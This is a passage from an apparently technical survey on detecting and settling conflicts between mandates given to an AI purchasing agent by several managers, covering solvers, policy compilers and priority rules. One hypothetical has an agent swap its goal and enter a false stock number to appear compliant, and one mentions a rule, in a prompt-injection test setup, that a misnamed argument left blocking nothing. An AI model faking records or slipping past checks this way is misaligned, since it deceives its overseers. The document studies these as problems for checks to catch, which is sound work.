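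**Accumulation.** If stock falls below 100 three times in a month, the operations manager's rule requires a third reorder, which would exceed the director's monthly cap. Conflicts over amounts are hard to represent even in simple cases. Robaldo and Pozzato leave to future work the handling of a duty to pay at least £10 combined with a prohibition on paying more than £5, as well as a £3,000 penalty that several people share.

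**Three or more mandates.** From 15 March until the audit, the reorder is impossible even on a weekday with plenty of money left in the budget. Yet any two of the three mandates are compatible:

| Mandates in force | What the agent can do when stock falls |
|---|---|
| Operations manager and finance director | Order the part from S |
| Operations manager and compliance officer | Order the part from U |
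| Finance director and compliance officer | Leave the part alone, since nobody requires the order |
| All three | Nothing that satisfies them all |

Checking the mandates two at a time would miss this conflict. It also depends on T not selling the part. If T began to stock it at €50, the agent could obey all three managers again without anyone changing a mandate.

**A change of role.** An analyst authorises an agent to audit a team's travel expenses. Halfway through the audit, the company makes the analyst a required approver of one of the reports. The agent is now auditing that report on behalf of someone who must approve it. Many companies forbid this under separation of duties, the principle that one person shouldn't control every step of a transaction. The mandate hasn't changed and the agent's credentials are still valid, so a system that checks only those will miss the conflict.

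An earlier paper by Lupu and Sloman, *Conflict analysis for management policies*, gives a similar example in which two policies permit the same manager to sign cheques and approve payments. Neither policy forbids anything, and they conflict only with the company's wider principle. Braga and colleagues note that conflicts between roles are common in multi-agent systems because one agent can play several roles.

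**Two agents and one resource.** Suppose S has 200 units of the part left. The purchasing agent must order 150, and a maintenance agent mandated by another manager must order 100. S can fill either order but not both, and neither agent can discover this by reading its own instructions. Charalambides, Flegkas and colleagues study conflicts of this kind in computer networks, where policies compete for bandwidth.

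### Whether joint compliance has to be impossible

The definition at the start of this section is close to the one in Goble's survey, where a conflict of duties is a situation in which an agent ought to do several things and can do any one of them, but not all. Robaldo and Pozzato prefer a definition based on the work of the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, in which two or more rules conflict if complying with one entails violating another or makes it impossible to use a permission. They regard Goble's definition as a special case of how duties interact with facts, though they don't call it wrong.

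Robaldo and Pozzato's example is a parking meter in Sketty, a district of Swansea, that takes only cash. Drivers must pay £3 to park, and a new law forbids paying in cash. A driver who parks there can't obey both rules, so this is a conflict by Goble's test. Robaldo and Pozzato emphasise that the meter causes the problem, since no rule requires cash. They label the incompatibility between the law and the meter "is necessarily violated by". But if the driver has a duty to pay at that meter, their program combines the duty with the fact that the meter takes only cash and also reports a conflict, so the two definitions give the same result.

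They are harder to reconcile when three mandates are involved. Ordering the part after 15 March doesn't entail violating the director's mandate, because the agent could order from S and violate the compliance officer's instead. Robaldo and Pozzato's program could still find the conflict if it started from a duty to order from S or U. Since S is banned, it would derive a duty to order from U, which conflicts with the director's prohibition. But the program has no general rule for deriving "order from S or U" from "order the part" and "only S and U sell it", so someone would have to add that duty by hand. Goble's test doesn't need this step because it only checks whether the agent can do everything required of it.

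The legal philosopher H. Hamner Hill objected in 1987 that testing for joint compliance is too narrow. As Braga and colleagues explain, the test works only for rules that someone can obey, which excludes permissions. Hill instead asks whether one rule defeats the purpose of another. A permission lets an agent choose whether to act, so a prohibition on that act conflicts with it. Hill calls this a collision, and reserves "contradiction" for duties that nobody can jointly fulfil. A third category, competition, covers clashes between separate systems of rules, such as a company's policy and a supplier's terms.

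Joint compliance is the better test for an agent choosing an action. If some course of action satisfies every mandate, the agent should take it, whether a rule or a practical obstacle has ruled out the others. Hill's broader test is more useful to the principals. Suppose the director forbids purchases from U, while the operations manager permits but does not require them. The agent can obey both by never buying from U, but the manager may be counting on U as a backup supplier.

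Goble's condition that each duty be possible by itself is also worth keeping. If no supplier will sell the part for €50, the agent can't carry out the reorder whatever the other two managers say. The principals then have no conflict to settle, and the operations manager has to change her price.

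## Finding conflicts before the agent acts

A program can find all the conflicts in the purchasing example before the agent orders anything. The managers then have time to change a rule, whereas an agent that discovers the problem at 09:00 on a Saturday may have nobody to ask. The search has four steps:

1. Translate the written policies into rules that a program can evaluate.
2. Compare the rules in pairs and flag any two that overlap and have opposite effects.
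3. Look for a situation that can occur and in which no course of action satisfies every rule.
4. Reduce each conflict to the smallest set of rules that still produces it, and consult the people who wrote them.

Most of the systems described below cover only one or two of these steps, and they generally assume a single policy.

### Translating policy into rules

Managers usually write policies in prose, which a language model can turn into rules. A mistranslation can create a conflict that nobody intended or hide a real one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counted the defects in such translations.

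Their system compiles a written policy into a gate that checks each tool call, much like Racioppi's proxy. Each rule has a condition and a list of tools. A "forbidden" rule blocks the tools while the condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until it holds. The language model may use only conditions from a list that a person prepared. The list also records which arguments each condition reads and which tools can make it true, so the compiler can find many mistakes just by comparing names.

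Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. An open-weight model with 26 billion parameters translated each policy five times. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidate rules it produced for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer.

| Defect | Airline | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
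| The rule demands the customer's approval for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The compiler then merged duplicates and dropped candidates without majority support across the five translations. That left 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the retailer. In a separate run without any of the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not have worked.

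Translating a policy into rules can create a conflict, as it did with the retailer's policy, which requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool before authentication, including the two lookup tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone or used any tool. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

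A mismatched argument name can hide a conflict instead. In a version of NOMOS for testing prompt injection, a "forbidden" rule never blocks anything if the argument it reads is missing. One such rule read "recipient", but the email tool's argument was "recipients", so the rule blocked nothing. If the compliance officer's ban read "supplier" and the ordering tool used "vendor", the ban would never apply, and a search for conflicts would wrongly show that the agent could reorder from S.

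Comparing names can't show that a rule has the right meaning. One telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should request it. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recordings of an agent that had worked without the gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This test requires recordings that a company with a new mandate won't have.

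A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. It produced 91 candidate rules for the airline, six of which read arguments that their tools didn't have. Another rule required authentication, but the airline system has no tool for that, so the rule would have permanently blocked all 14 tools.

A translation can also leave rules out. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retailer's. Some of the other sections may contain nothing to enforce, but if the translation omits a real rule, no later step can find conflicts involving that rule.

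The compiled rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the share that broke the retailer's policy from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate hand-written rules covering 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. These are good results for enforcing one policy, but the tests didn't involve principals who disagreed.

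The structural checks for deadlock also examine one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues wrote two rules that each blocked the tool needed to satisfy the other, and the file containing them loaded without a warning. The same deadlock could happen if one manager forbade orders from S before an audit and another forbade paying for an audit before S had an order.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much of the translation from policy to code a person has to check. In one version of the system, a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, code that tests for compliance, and a proof that the code matches the specification. A computer checks the proof, so a person only has to compare the specification with the original policy.

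### Comparing rules in pairs

Once the rules share a format, a program can compare every pair. It checks whether the scopes of the two rules overlap in each field: agent, action, object, amount, time and conditions. If any field has no overlap, the two rules never apply to the same act. Otherwise, the program flags the pair if one rule requires or permits what the other forbids.

In the purchasing example, it flags all three pairs of mandates. The reorder duty overlaps with the director's prohibitions on orders from U, weekend orders and orders above the monthly cap, and with the compliance officer's ban on orders from S. The director also permits orders from S that the officer forbids. Yet on an ordinary weekday, with enough budget left, the agent can satisfy any two of the mandates.

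To see why the program raises these false alarms, it helps to distinguish types of overlap. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, describe three, building on work by Alf Ross from 1958:

- direct, where both rules cover the same behaviour
- indirect, where one rule's behaviour is a special case of the other's
- intersecting, where the behaviours share some cases but each also has cases of its own

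Olson and colleagues show that some apparent conflicts of this kind aren't real. Under the inheritance principle, a duty to help cook is also a duty to help, but a duty to cook isn't a duty to cook vegetables. Prohibitions work the other way, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables either.

A duty and a prohibition are certain to conflict if every way of performing the duty is a case of the forbidden act. For example, a duty to order the part from S would conflict with the compliance officer's ban on buying from S. The operations manager's actual duty doesn't specify a supplier, so it only intersects with the ban. The program can't tell whether the two conflict without knowing whether another supplier is available.

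Comparing every pair of rules takes little computation, since 100 rules make only 4,950 pairs. Researchers on multi-agent systems have developed many methods for finding conflicts between norms, and Santos and others surveyed these methods in 2017. But a test for opposite effects misses the conflict between two duties that compete for the same 200 parts, because neither duty forbids anything. It also misses conflicts that arise only when three rules apply together. Checking every set of three isn't a good solution, because 100 rules make 161,700 triples and a conflict might involve four rules.

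### Searching for a situation with no way out

It is better to test all the mandates M₁, …, Mₙ together and look for a possible situation in which every course of action breaks at least one of them:

∃e ∈ R ∀a ∈ A(e): ¬(M₁(e, a) ∧ … ∧ Mₙ(e, a))

R is the set of situations that can occur, and A(e) is the set of courses of action available in situation e, including doing nothing.

An SMT solver can do this search. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) The solver takes constraints on numbers, times and choices, and tries to find values that satisfy them all or prove that none exist. For the reorder, the agent has to choose a supplier s and a time h. If stock falls below 100 at time t, these are the constraints:

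| Origin | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Operations manager | h is between t and t + 24 hours |
| Finance director | h falls on Monday to Friday |
| Finance director | s is S or T |
| Finance director | €7,500 ≤ €8,000 |
| Finance director | Money already spent this month + €7,500 ≤ €20,000 |
| Compliance officer | s is not S, until S passes its audit |
| Fact about the market | s is S or U |

Suppose first that stock falls below 100 at 09:00 on a Saturday, when S has passed its audit and the agent has spent nothing that month. The agent must order by 09:00 on Sunday, but the director forbids orders at any hour in between, so no value of h works. If the programmer leaves t open to find every time this can happen, the result is any time on a Saturday. If the director meant "Monday to Friday" to cover only office hours, from 09:00 to 17:00, this period would grow from 24 hours to 40, running from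 Friday at 17:00 to Sunday at 09:00.

The solver's input must also include whether stock can fall on a Saturday. If the factory takes parts from the store only on weekdays, and nobody corrects the count at weekends, this conflict can't occur. Leaving out those facts would produce a false alarm.

Suppose stock falls on a Wednesday, for the third time that month. The first two reorders cost €15,000, and a third would bring spending to €22,500, above the €20,000 limit. Each reorder adds 150 units, so this can happen only if the factory uses about 300 units between the first and third falls. If it never uses more than 250 in a month, the conflict can't occur.

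Other orders can use up the budget sooner. After buying €13,000 of bearings, the agent can't afford even one reorder, because the total would reach €20,500. The agent can prevent this by buying fewer bearings and keeping enough money for the reorder. But three reorders won't fit in the budget whatever the agent does, so the principals need to change a rule to allow them. The program should therefore report the two problems separately.

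In the supplier conflict, the solver finds no permitted value of s for any time or budget. The conflict therefore occurs whenever stock falls below 100 between 15 March and the audit.

### Finding the smallest conflicting set

The managers need to know which rules to discuss, and not merely that their mandates conflict. To find out, the program leaves out one rule at a time and runs the solver again. If the agent still can't comply, the rule wasn't needed for the conflict and stays out. If the agent can now comply, the program puts the rule back. Here is the procedure for a Tuesday after 15 March, before the agent has spent anything that month:

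| Rule left out | Can the agent comply now? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday only | No | Leaves it out |
| €8,000 an order | No | Leaves it out |
| €20,000 a month | No | Leaves it out |
| Orders only from S or T | Yes, by ordering from U | Puts it back |
| Ban on S | Yes, by ordering from S | Puts it back |
| Duty to reorder | Yes, by ordering nothing | Puts it back |

The last three rules remain, and each comes from a different principal. The other two conflicts involve fewer people:

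| Conflict | Smallest conflicting set | Whom to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Stock falls on Saturday | Duty to reorder; Monday to Friday only | Operations manager and finance director |
| Third reorder in a month | Duty to reorder; €20,000 a month | Operations manager and finance director |
| No supplier after 15 March | Duty to reorder; orders only from S or T; ban on S | All three |

The program should test each of the director's limits separately. If it treated the director's mandate as one block, it would identify the right person but not the limit that causes the conflict.

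Several conflicts can occur at once. Suppose stock falls on a Saturday in late March while S is still awaiting its audit. If the program leaves out the weekday rule first, the agent still has no supplier, and the program finds the three-way conflict. If it leaves out the ban first, the agent still has no permitted hour, and the program finds the weekend conflict. Each result is correct but incomplete. If the compliance officer saw only the three-way conflict and lifted the ban, the agent would still be unable to order before its deadline. The program therefore has to look for every conflict, and in the worst case the number of conflicts grows exponentially with the number of rules.

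The report should also include the facts behind each conflict, since the three managers might prefer to persuade T to stock the part.

### What existing tools can decide

Tools for access-control policies answer narrower questions. Margrave, which dates from 2005, analyses policies written in XACML. It can find requests that get a particular decision and requests that get different decisions under two versions of a policy. If the finance director edited the supplier list, for example, Margrave could show which orders would get a different decision.

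Cedar's analyser translates policies into constraints for a solver and can check whether two sets of policies always give the same verdict. Yu and colleagues note that it also checks for policies that conflict or are vacuous. Either tool could detect that the director permits orders from S while the compliance officer forbids them. But neither XACML nor Cedar can express the duty to reorder, so neither tool could detect that the agent has no permitted way to carry it out.

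CLAN, from 2009, handles duties as well. It analyses contracts written in a formal language called CL and reports sequences of actions that lead to a conflict, such as a duty to take an action that is also prohibited. CL describes actions and their order, but not hours or sums of money, so someone would have to encode the weekend and the monthly cap by hand.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to search sequences of tool calls, with the aim of turning written manuals into tests for AI agents. For example, a manual on buying company hardware forbids an agent from creating a purchase order for a monitor that the warehouse has in stock.

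A language model translates each passage twice, independently. One translation is a list of checks on which calls the agent must or must not make, and in what order. The other is a world model that describes when each call is allowed and what it changes. The solver then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls that pass the checks but violate the world model. It also searches for sequences that the world model allows but that fail exactly one check. When it finds a disagreement, a language model proposes a repair, for up to five rounds.

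Of the 703 test cases that the system generated in six domains, 285 reached the final benchmark. Most of the others were excluded because automatic repairs hadn't resolved every disagreement between the two translations, and Anand and colleagues didn't review those cases by hand. Two translations of the same passage often disagree, so it would be unwise to look for conflicts between principals in one unchecked translation. When Anand and colleagues inspected the validated cases, they found none in which both translations contained the same invented rule.

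The same method could compare two principals' mandates, but to establish a conflict, the solver would have to show that in some situation no sequence satisfies both. A sequence that satisfies one mandate and violates the other shows only that their rules differ. For example, ordering the part from U satisfies the operations manager's mandate and violates the finance director's, but ordering from S might satisfy both.

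He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, verify an agent's plan before it makes any tool call. The agent writes the plan as a graph of steps, with a condition on each exit from a step. A verifier checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that every path complies with policy, and that the agent can't get stuck. For the last check, it has to prove the following for every step s that has conditions on its exits:

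Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

Σ(s) describes what can be true when the agent reaches step s, and g₁ to gₙ are the conditions on its exits. Suppose the reorder plan has a step for choosing a supplier, with one exit if S has passed its audit and another if T sells the part. After 15 March, both conditions might be false, so the verifier rejects the plan before the agent contacts anyone. The rejection gives the agent a reason to raise the problem early, though it doesn't prove that the mandates conflict, because a different plan might work.

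He and colleagues tested their system on 207 tasks with four language models. The average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. No run violated the specifications, as expected, because a monitor blocks any call that would violate them. The higher success rate suggests that a verified plan helps an agent recover after the monitor blocks a call.

### Where the search falls short

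Every result depends on facts that aren't in the mandates, such as who sells the part and how fast the factory uses it. If nobody knows whether T sells the part, the program can run the search under each assumption and report that the supplier conflict depends on the answer.

Bhat and colleagues let each rule return true, false or unknown. They count a partial chain of reasoning as compliant with the policy as long as no rule returns false, so missing information doesn't interrupt the model. This is sensible while the model is still thinking, but an agent about to spend €7,500 should treat "unknown" as a reason to wait.

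The search also grows quickly with the number of steps. If the agent can choose among 10 calls at each step, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences of 16 calls. A solver doesn't try them one by one, but Anand and colleagues found that solving time rose significantly with the step limit, especially when the solver had to prove that no bad sequence existed.

A search with a limit can miss conflicts that arise beyond that limit. If each reorder took six calls, the third would end at the 18th call, and a search of 16 calls would miss the conflict over the monthly cap. The programmer could start the search with €15,000 already spent, so that a single reorder would reveal the conflict. But someone would then have to show separately that the agent can reach that total.

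Secrecy is a harder problem. A compliance officer who suspects fraud at S may not want the operations manager to know about the ban. A trusted program that holds all the mandates can run the search without showing the managers each other's rules, but its results may reveal the ban. If it tells the operations manager only that her reorder conflicts with something, she could rewrite her rule to name S and ask again. If the conflict remained on an ordinary weekday with plenty of money left, she could guess that someone had banned S.

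One solution is to send the full report only to a reviewer whom all the principals trust with their mandates. If the principals work for different companies, there may be no such person. Cryptographic methods let the principals compute joint answers without revealing their inputs to one another, but the operations manager could still draw conclusions from those answers. If the principals won't allow a joint search, the conflict may go unnoticed until the agent tries to act.

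### What is left for the moment of action

Some conflicts depend on what the agent has already done. The agent can avoid running out of money for a reorder by reserving part of the budget. If it has spent m this month and r is the reserve, it may place an optional order of x only if

m + x + r ≤ €20,000

Suppose the reserve is €7,500, enough for one reorder. The agent can buy €6,500 of bearings from T, since that brings the total, including the reserve, to €14,000. A second €6,500 order would bring it to €20,500, so the agent must refuse it. Without the reserve, both bearings orders would go through and the agent couldn't reorder the part when stock fell. The disadvantage is that the company may turn down useful orders in a month when it never needs the reserve.

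Permissions and facts can also change between a check and the action it allows. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles this by separating authorisation from the final commitment. When the agent asks to act, the system checks the request and issues a single-use reservation for exactly that action. Before the action becomes final, the system checks that the policy and the relevant facts haven't changed. If they have, the reservation is void and the agent must ask again.

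Suppose S has passed its audit, and the agent reserves an order for €7,500 at 10:00. At 10:05 the compliance officer withdraws the approval. If the agent tries to complete the order at 10:10, the second check stops it, whereas a system that checked only at 10:00 would let it through. The second check works only if somebody records the withdrawal, because it won't detect a change that the officer only mentions to a colleague.

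Zhu and Wang focus mainly on subgoals, which agents create for themselves during long tasks. Suppose the purchasing agent can't find a permitted supplier and replaces the goal "order 150 units" with "make the stock record show at least 100 units". If it has permission to correct stock records, it could achieve the new goal by entering a false number. A check on each tool call would let this through, because the agent is allowed to edit the record and no rule restricts its reasons for doing so.

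In Zhu and Wang's system, a principal first approves a structured contract for the whole task. Whenever the agent adds or changes a subgoal, it must submit a structured description and evidence that the system can check. The subgoal must not allow any sequence of actions that the parent goal excludes, it must preserve outstanding obligations, and completing it along with any remaining work must satisfy the parent goal. The false stock record fails the last condition because changing a number doesn't place an order. The agent's explanation of why the subgoal is useful has no effect on the decision.

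The system can allow the change, deny it, require fresh authorisation or return "indeterminate", and it proceeds only if the verdict is "allow". Zhu and Wang tested it on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one plan stayed within the approved task and the other drifted outside it. The full system completed all 48 valid plans. These are the results for the plans that drifted, under three of the checks they compared:

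| Check | Invalid plans that went through | Plans that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted actions | 44 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| A check of the whole planned sequence, including earlier actions | 11 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| The full system | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The middle check also performed well. Of the 11 plans it let through, five used resources outside the task, five relied on outdated authorisation, and one combined subtasks without the required evidence. None contained a forbidden sequence of actions.

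These results show that the implementation works as designed, but they provide little evidence about how often real agents drift. Zhu and Wang constructed the cases themselves, with only 25 distinct structures, and the tests used prepared plans instead of live language models. The checks are fast, taking a median of about 84 microseconds for a change of subgoal on one computer.

Combining subtasks can take much more computation, because the system has to examine every permitted order of their actions. Two independent subtasks of five actions each can interleave in 252 ways, and three can interleave in 756,756. The implementation does not proceed if it would have to examine more than 4,096 combined sequences.

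The system also accepts only one principal per task. It treats resources as names without quantities, so it can't reserve part of a budget. To use it for the purchasing agent, somebody would have to merge the three mandates into one contract and add a separate counter for the money. Between 15 March and the audit, the agent couldn't fulfil that contract if stock ran low, so the managers would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

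## Rules that settle a conflict automatically

A settlement rule determines in advance which mandate yields when the agent can't obey them all. A good test case is the third reorder, on a Wednesday in May, when S has passed its audit and stock of the part has just fallen below 100 for the third time that month. The first two reorders cost €15,000 in total, so a third would exceed the finance director's monthly cap of €20,000 by €2,500. Suppose the operations manager has signed a grant for the reorder as well as the duty, so that her mandate both permits and requires the order, while the director's prohibits it.

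### Denial, permission and position in a list

XACML, the access-control standard, calls a settlement rule a combining algorithm. Each rule or policy that applies to a request returns "permit" or "deny", and the algorithm turns these verdicts into one. OASIS describes four:

- Deny-overrides: one "deny" makes the result "deny", whatever the other verdicts are.
- Permit-overrides: one "permit" makes the result "permit".
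- First-applicable: the result is the verdict of the first rule in the list that applies to the request.
- Only-one-applicable: if exactly one policy applies, its verdict is the result. If several apply, the result is "indeterminate".

If the company loads each manager's mandate as a separate policy, deny-overrides stops the third reorder and permit-overrides lets it through. Under first-applicable, the result depends on the order of the list, so putting the oldest mandate first would stop the reorder. Only-one-applicable returns no decision, which at least reveals that two mandates overlap. But it does the same when both policies permit the request, so it would also hold up the first reorder of the month, which nobody objects to.

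The 2013 edition of the standard, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2013), lists eight current algorithms and four older versions. One of the eight, deny-unless-permit, returns "permit" if any policy permits the request and "deny" otherwise. Racioppi's published decision function works in much the same way, so a permission outranks a ban there.

Deny-overrides works better when there are several principals, as long as the system returns "not applicable" for a mandate that doesn't cover the request and refuses any request that no mandate covers. A company should still test its software on a known conflict, because the standard defines the algorithms in English. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who wrote a formal version, warn that the English text leads to misinterpretation.

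McGuinness also favours restriction in a blog post on running mandates inside a company. The stricter constraint governs, and if narrowing the scope doesn't resolve a conflict, a person has to decide before the agent continues. This is a sensible default for purchases, since the agent can still send a blocked order an hour later, while S may not agree to cancel an order it has accepted. But a delay can also be expensive, because the production line stops if the parts run out before June.

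For emergencies, McGuinness recommends a separate mandate with a time limit and heavy auditing, instead of quietly widening an existing one. The director could sign an emergency mandate in advance that allows one extra reorder a month.

### Rank, specificity and recency

Lawyers traditionally use three rules to settle conflicts between laws: the law from the higher authority wins (*lex superior*), the more specific law wins (*lex specialis*), or the later law wins (*lex posterior*). Olson and colleagues note that designers of multi-agent systems commonly use the same rules.

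**Rank.** This rule cannot settle the conflict yet because nobody has said whether the finance director outranks the operations manager. Ranking them by subject, with the director deciding about money and the manager about stock, would not settle the third reorder, which concerns both.

**Specificity.** Most people would call the operations manager's mandate more specific than the director's, because hers covers one part and the director's covers them all. Under a stricter test, a mandate is more specific only if the other covers all of its cases and more. Neither mandate meets that test, because the cap also limits orders for bearings, while her duty also covers the first two reorders, which the cap allows. If the program looks only at the present situation, her mandate is more specific, because with €15,000 spent the cap prohibits every order above €5,000, and the reorder is one such order.

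**Recency** gives priority to the newest mandate. If a manager's mandate dates from 1 March and the director's from 5 January, the manager's wins. But if the director signs a new mandate every month, as Racioppi's format encourages, his 1 May mandate wins, even though neither of them has changed their mind.

Preferring the more specific or more recent rule makes most sense when one person wrote both rules. A manager who bans purchases from S and later asks for one order from S probably means to make an exception. That inference fails when the rules come from different people, so the operations manager's signature in March is not evidence that the finance director has given up the cap.

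### The intersection of hard boundaries

Ferreira permits only what every party's non-negotiable boundaries allow:

𝓑_allowed = ⋂ 𝓑_p, for every party p in 𝒫

𝒫 is the set of parties whose boundaries bind the agent, and 𝓑_p is the set of actions that p's boundaries allow. Any one party's boundary can therefore forbid an action, so the third reorder fails, as it does under deny-overrides.

The intersection is more useful than a verdict on a single request because it also contains whatever the agent can still do. With €5,000 left, the agent could order 100 units at €50, bringing the month's total to exactly €20,000. The director's grant permits that order. It doesn't fulfil the operations manager's duty, which requires 150 units, but the factory gets two thirds of the parts. If the manager had set a minimum of 100 units, the mandates wouldn't conflict.

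The intersection determines what the agent may do, but it can still leave a duty unmet. Ferreira lets the agent wait, defer, monitor or do nothing even when no outward action is allowed. An agent could therefore stay within every boundary while the factory runs out of parts. A programmer could try to prevent this by treating the duty as a boundary that forbids not ordering. The intersection for the third reorder would then be empty, which correctly reveals a mandate conflict but leaves the agent with no permitted action.

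Ferreira treats preferences differently from boundaries. When preferences conflict, the agent needs an explicit, accountable rule and must not silently average them. For example, if the director would like to spend less than €15,000 a month and the operations manager would like a larger stock, the agent shouldn't choose its own compromise and present it as what they both wanted. Ferreira's definition doesn't specify which rule to use.

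### What happens to the third reorder

| Rule | Outcome | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Denial wins | No order | Operations manager, whose line may stop |
| Permission wins | Order goes out | Finance director, whose cap is exceeded by €2,500 |
| First match wins | Depends on the list; no order if the oldest mandate comes first | Whoever is lower in the list |
| Only one policy may apply | No decision | Operations manager, until somebody decides |
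| Higher rank wins | Unknown until the company ranks the two | The lower-ranked manager |
| More specific mandate wins | Order goes out, on the usual reading | Finance director |
| Later mandate wins | Order goes out, unless the director has re-signed | Finance director |
| Intersection of boundaries | No order for 150 units; 100 units still possible | Operations manager |

None of these rules accounts for the size of the loss. Exceeding the cap by €2,500 is minor if a stopped line costs €50,000 a day, but is serious if the company needs the money for wages.

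### When the rules disagree

A company that adopts several rules also has to decide which to apply first. Suppose the operations manager had named S in her March mandate. Her duty to order one part from S would be more specific than the compliance officer's ban on all purchases from S, but the ban is later. The order would go out if the company applied the specificity rule first, but not if it started with the recency rule.

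Putting the rules in a fixed order doesn't always help. Consider a program that prefers the more specific mandate and, if neither is more specific, the later one. Three managers have written instructions for the last of the budget:

- 1 March: if a motor fails during a night shift, spend the money on a new motor.
- 10 March: if stock of the part is low, spend the money on the part.
- 15 March: if a motor fails, spend the money on repairs.

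One night a motor fails while stock is low, and three instructions conflict. The instruction about the new motor overrides the one about repairs because its condition is narrower. The instruction about repairs overrides the one about the part because their conditions are unrelated and the repairs instruction is later. The instruction about the part overrides the one about the new motor for the same reason. Each instruction loses to another, so a program that compares them in pairs may choose differently depending on which pair it compares first. A single ranking of all the mandates would prevent this, but somebody would have to maintain it.

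Managers can also exploit the rules. Under recency, the finance director could win by re-signing an unchanged mandate every morning, and the operations manager could respond by re-signing hers at noon. If the company counted only changes to a mandate's content, the director could lower the cap slightly, to €19,999. Under specificity, both managers could lengthen their mandates without any change in their aims. The operations manager could add needless detail, such as "for line 2, on weekdays in May", and the director could respond by listing every part number.

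If prohibitions override permissions, everyone who can sign a prohibition has a veto and may not have to deal with the consequences. A compliance officer could ban every supplier with a doubtful record and leave the operations manager to handle the shortages. If permissions override prohibitions, anyone who can sign a permission can undo everyone else's limits. A rule based on rank encourages junior managers to find a senior manager who will sign for them, and a first-applicable rule gives power to whoever maintains the list.

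A company can reduce these problems by limiting the subjects on which each principal can write mandates. It should also notify principals whenever a rule overrides one of their mandates, because they can then easily spot repeated overrides in favor of a mandate that somebody keeps re-signing.

### A calculus in which the later statement wins

Olson and colleagues developed a defeasible deontic calculus to work out what a person wants after making several statements that seem to clash. "Defeasible" means that new information can cancel a conclusion. The calculus separates what the person said from what a program infers, and works like this:

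1. Record each statement as a duty, a prohibition or an option, with its conditions and date.
2. Apply the inheritance principle, which extends duties to more general acts and prohibitions to more specific ones.
3. Before accepting a conclusion, look for a contradictory statement that isn't older. A duty fails if the contradictory statement concerns the same act or a more general one. A prohibition fails if it concerns the same act or a more specific one that includes, or equals, the act in question.

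We can apply this to the third reorder by treating the company as one speaker. With €15,000 spent, the company has prohibited orders above €5,000 but also required one particular order for €7,500.

| Earlier statement | Later statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cap, in January | The duty, in March | The agent must reorder, but the cap still blocks other orders above €5,000 |
| The duty, in March | The cap, re-signed in May | The cap cancels the duty for as long as €15,000 is spent |

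A later specific duty makes an exception to an earlier general prohibition, but a later general prohibition completely overrides an earlier specific duty wherever both apply (Theorems 9 and 10). If two statements concern exactly the same act, the later one takes precedence (Theorem 1).

Olson and colleagues argue that specificity doesn't decide which norm wins. They found no real conflict in the cases where the more specific norm wins whichever norm came first. For example, "you must cook" and "you can't cook vegetables" are compatible because the cook can make something else, so the prohibition holds without a special rule. When two statements contradict each other, the later one wins, and specificity affects only how much of the earlier one stays in force.

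This conclusion depends heavily on when each rule was issued. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, repeats an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which one rule forbids eating with your fingers and another tells you to eat asparagus that way. The calculus treats the asparagus rule as an exception if it comes second, but cancels it if the general ban comes second. Most people would keep the exception in either case, so a rule's specificity seems to be better evidence of the speaker's intention than its place in the order.

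The calculus also cannot be used to detect the three-way conflict from late March. Under its rules, the duty to order the part does not conflict with a ban on S alone or a ban on U alone, and there is no rule for combining both bans with the fact that only S and U sell the part.

The theorems establish what follows from the axioms, and Olson and colleagues are still implementing the calculus in a working system. They consider only the norms of one person or institution and leave merging different people's norms to future work. That is a serious limitation for an agent with three principals, because if the agent treats them as one speaker, whoever signed last prevails.

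### Choosing which rules to keep before deployment

Joyce's dissertation settles conflicts before the agent starts work, so that it doesn't have to reason about them later. A program draws a graph with a node for each rule and a line between any two rules that conflict. It then colours the nodes so that no line joins two of the same colour. Rules that share a colour never conflict in pairs, so the program can choose among the colours:

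1. Score each colour by counting how often its rules beat a conflicting rule under the chosen policy, such as rank or recency.
2. Keep the colour with the highest score and drop the other rules.
3. Restore any dropped rule that conflicts with none of the kept ones.
4. In the fullest version, restore the remaining rules too, with exceptions for cases where a stronger rule applies. Joyce calls this curtailment.

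Suppose the company uses this method on 15 March with six rules: the duty to reorder, the director's four limits and the ban on S. Lines connect the duty to the monthly cap and the weekday rule. Joyce's colouring algorithm gives the duty one colour and those two limits another. The €8,000 limit, the supplier list and the ban on S don't conflict with any single rule, so they get the first available colour, which is the duty's. Under recency, the duty takes priority over the cap and the weekday rule, so its colour wins by two points to none.

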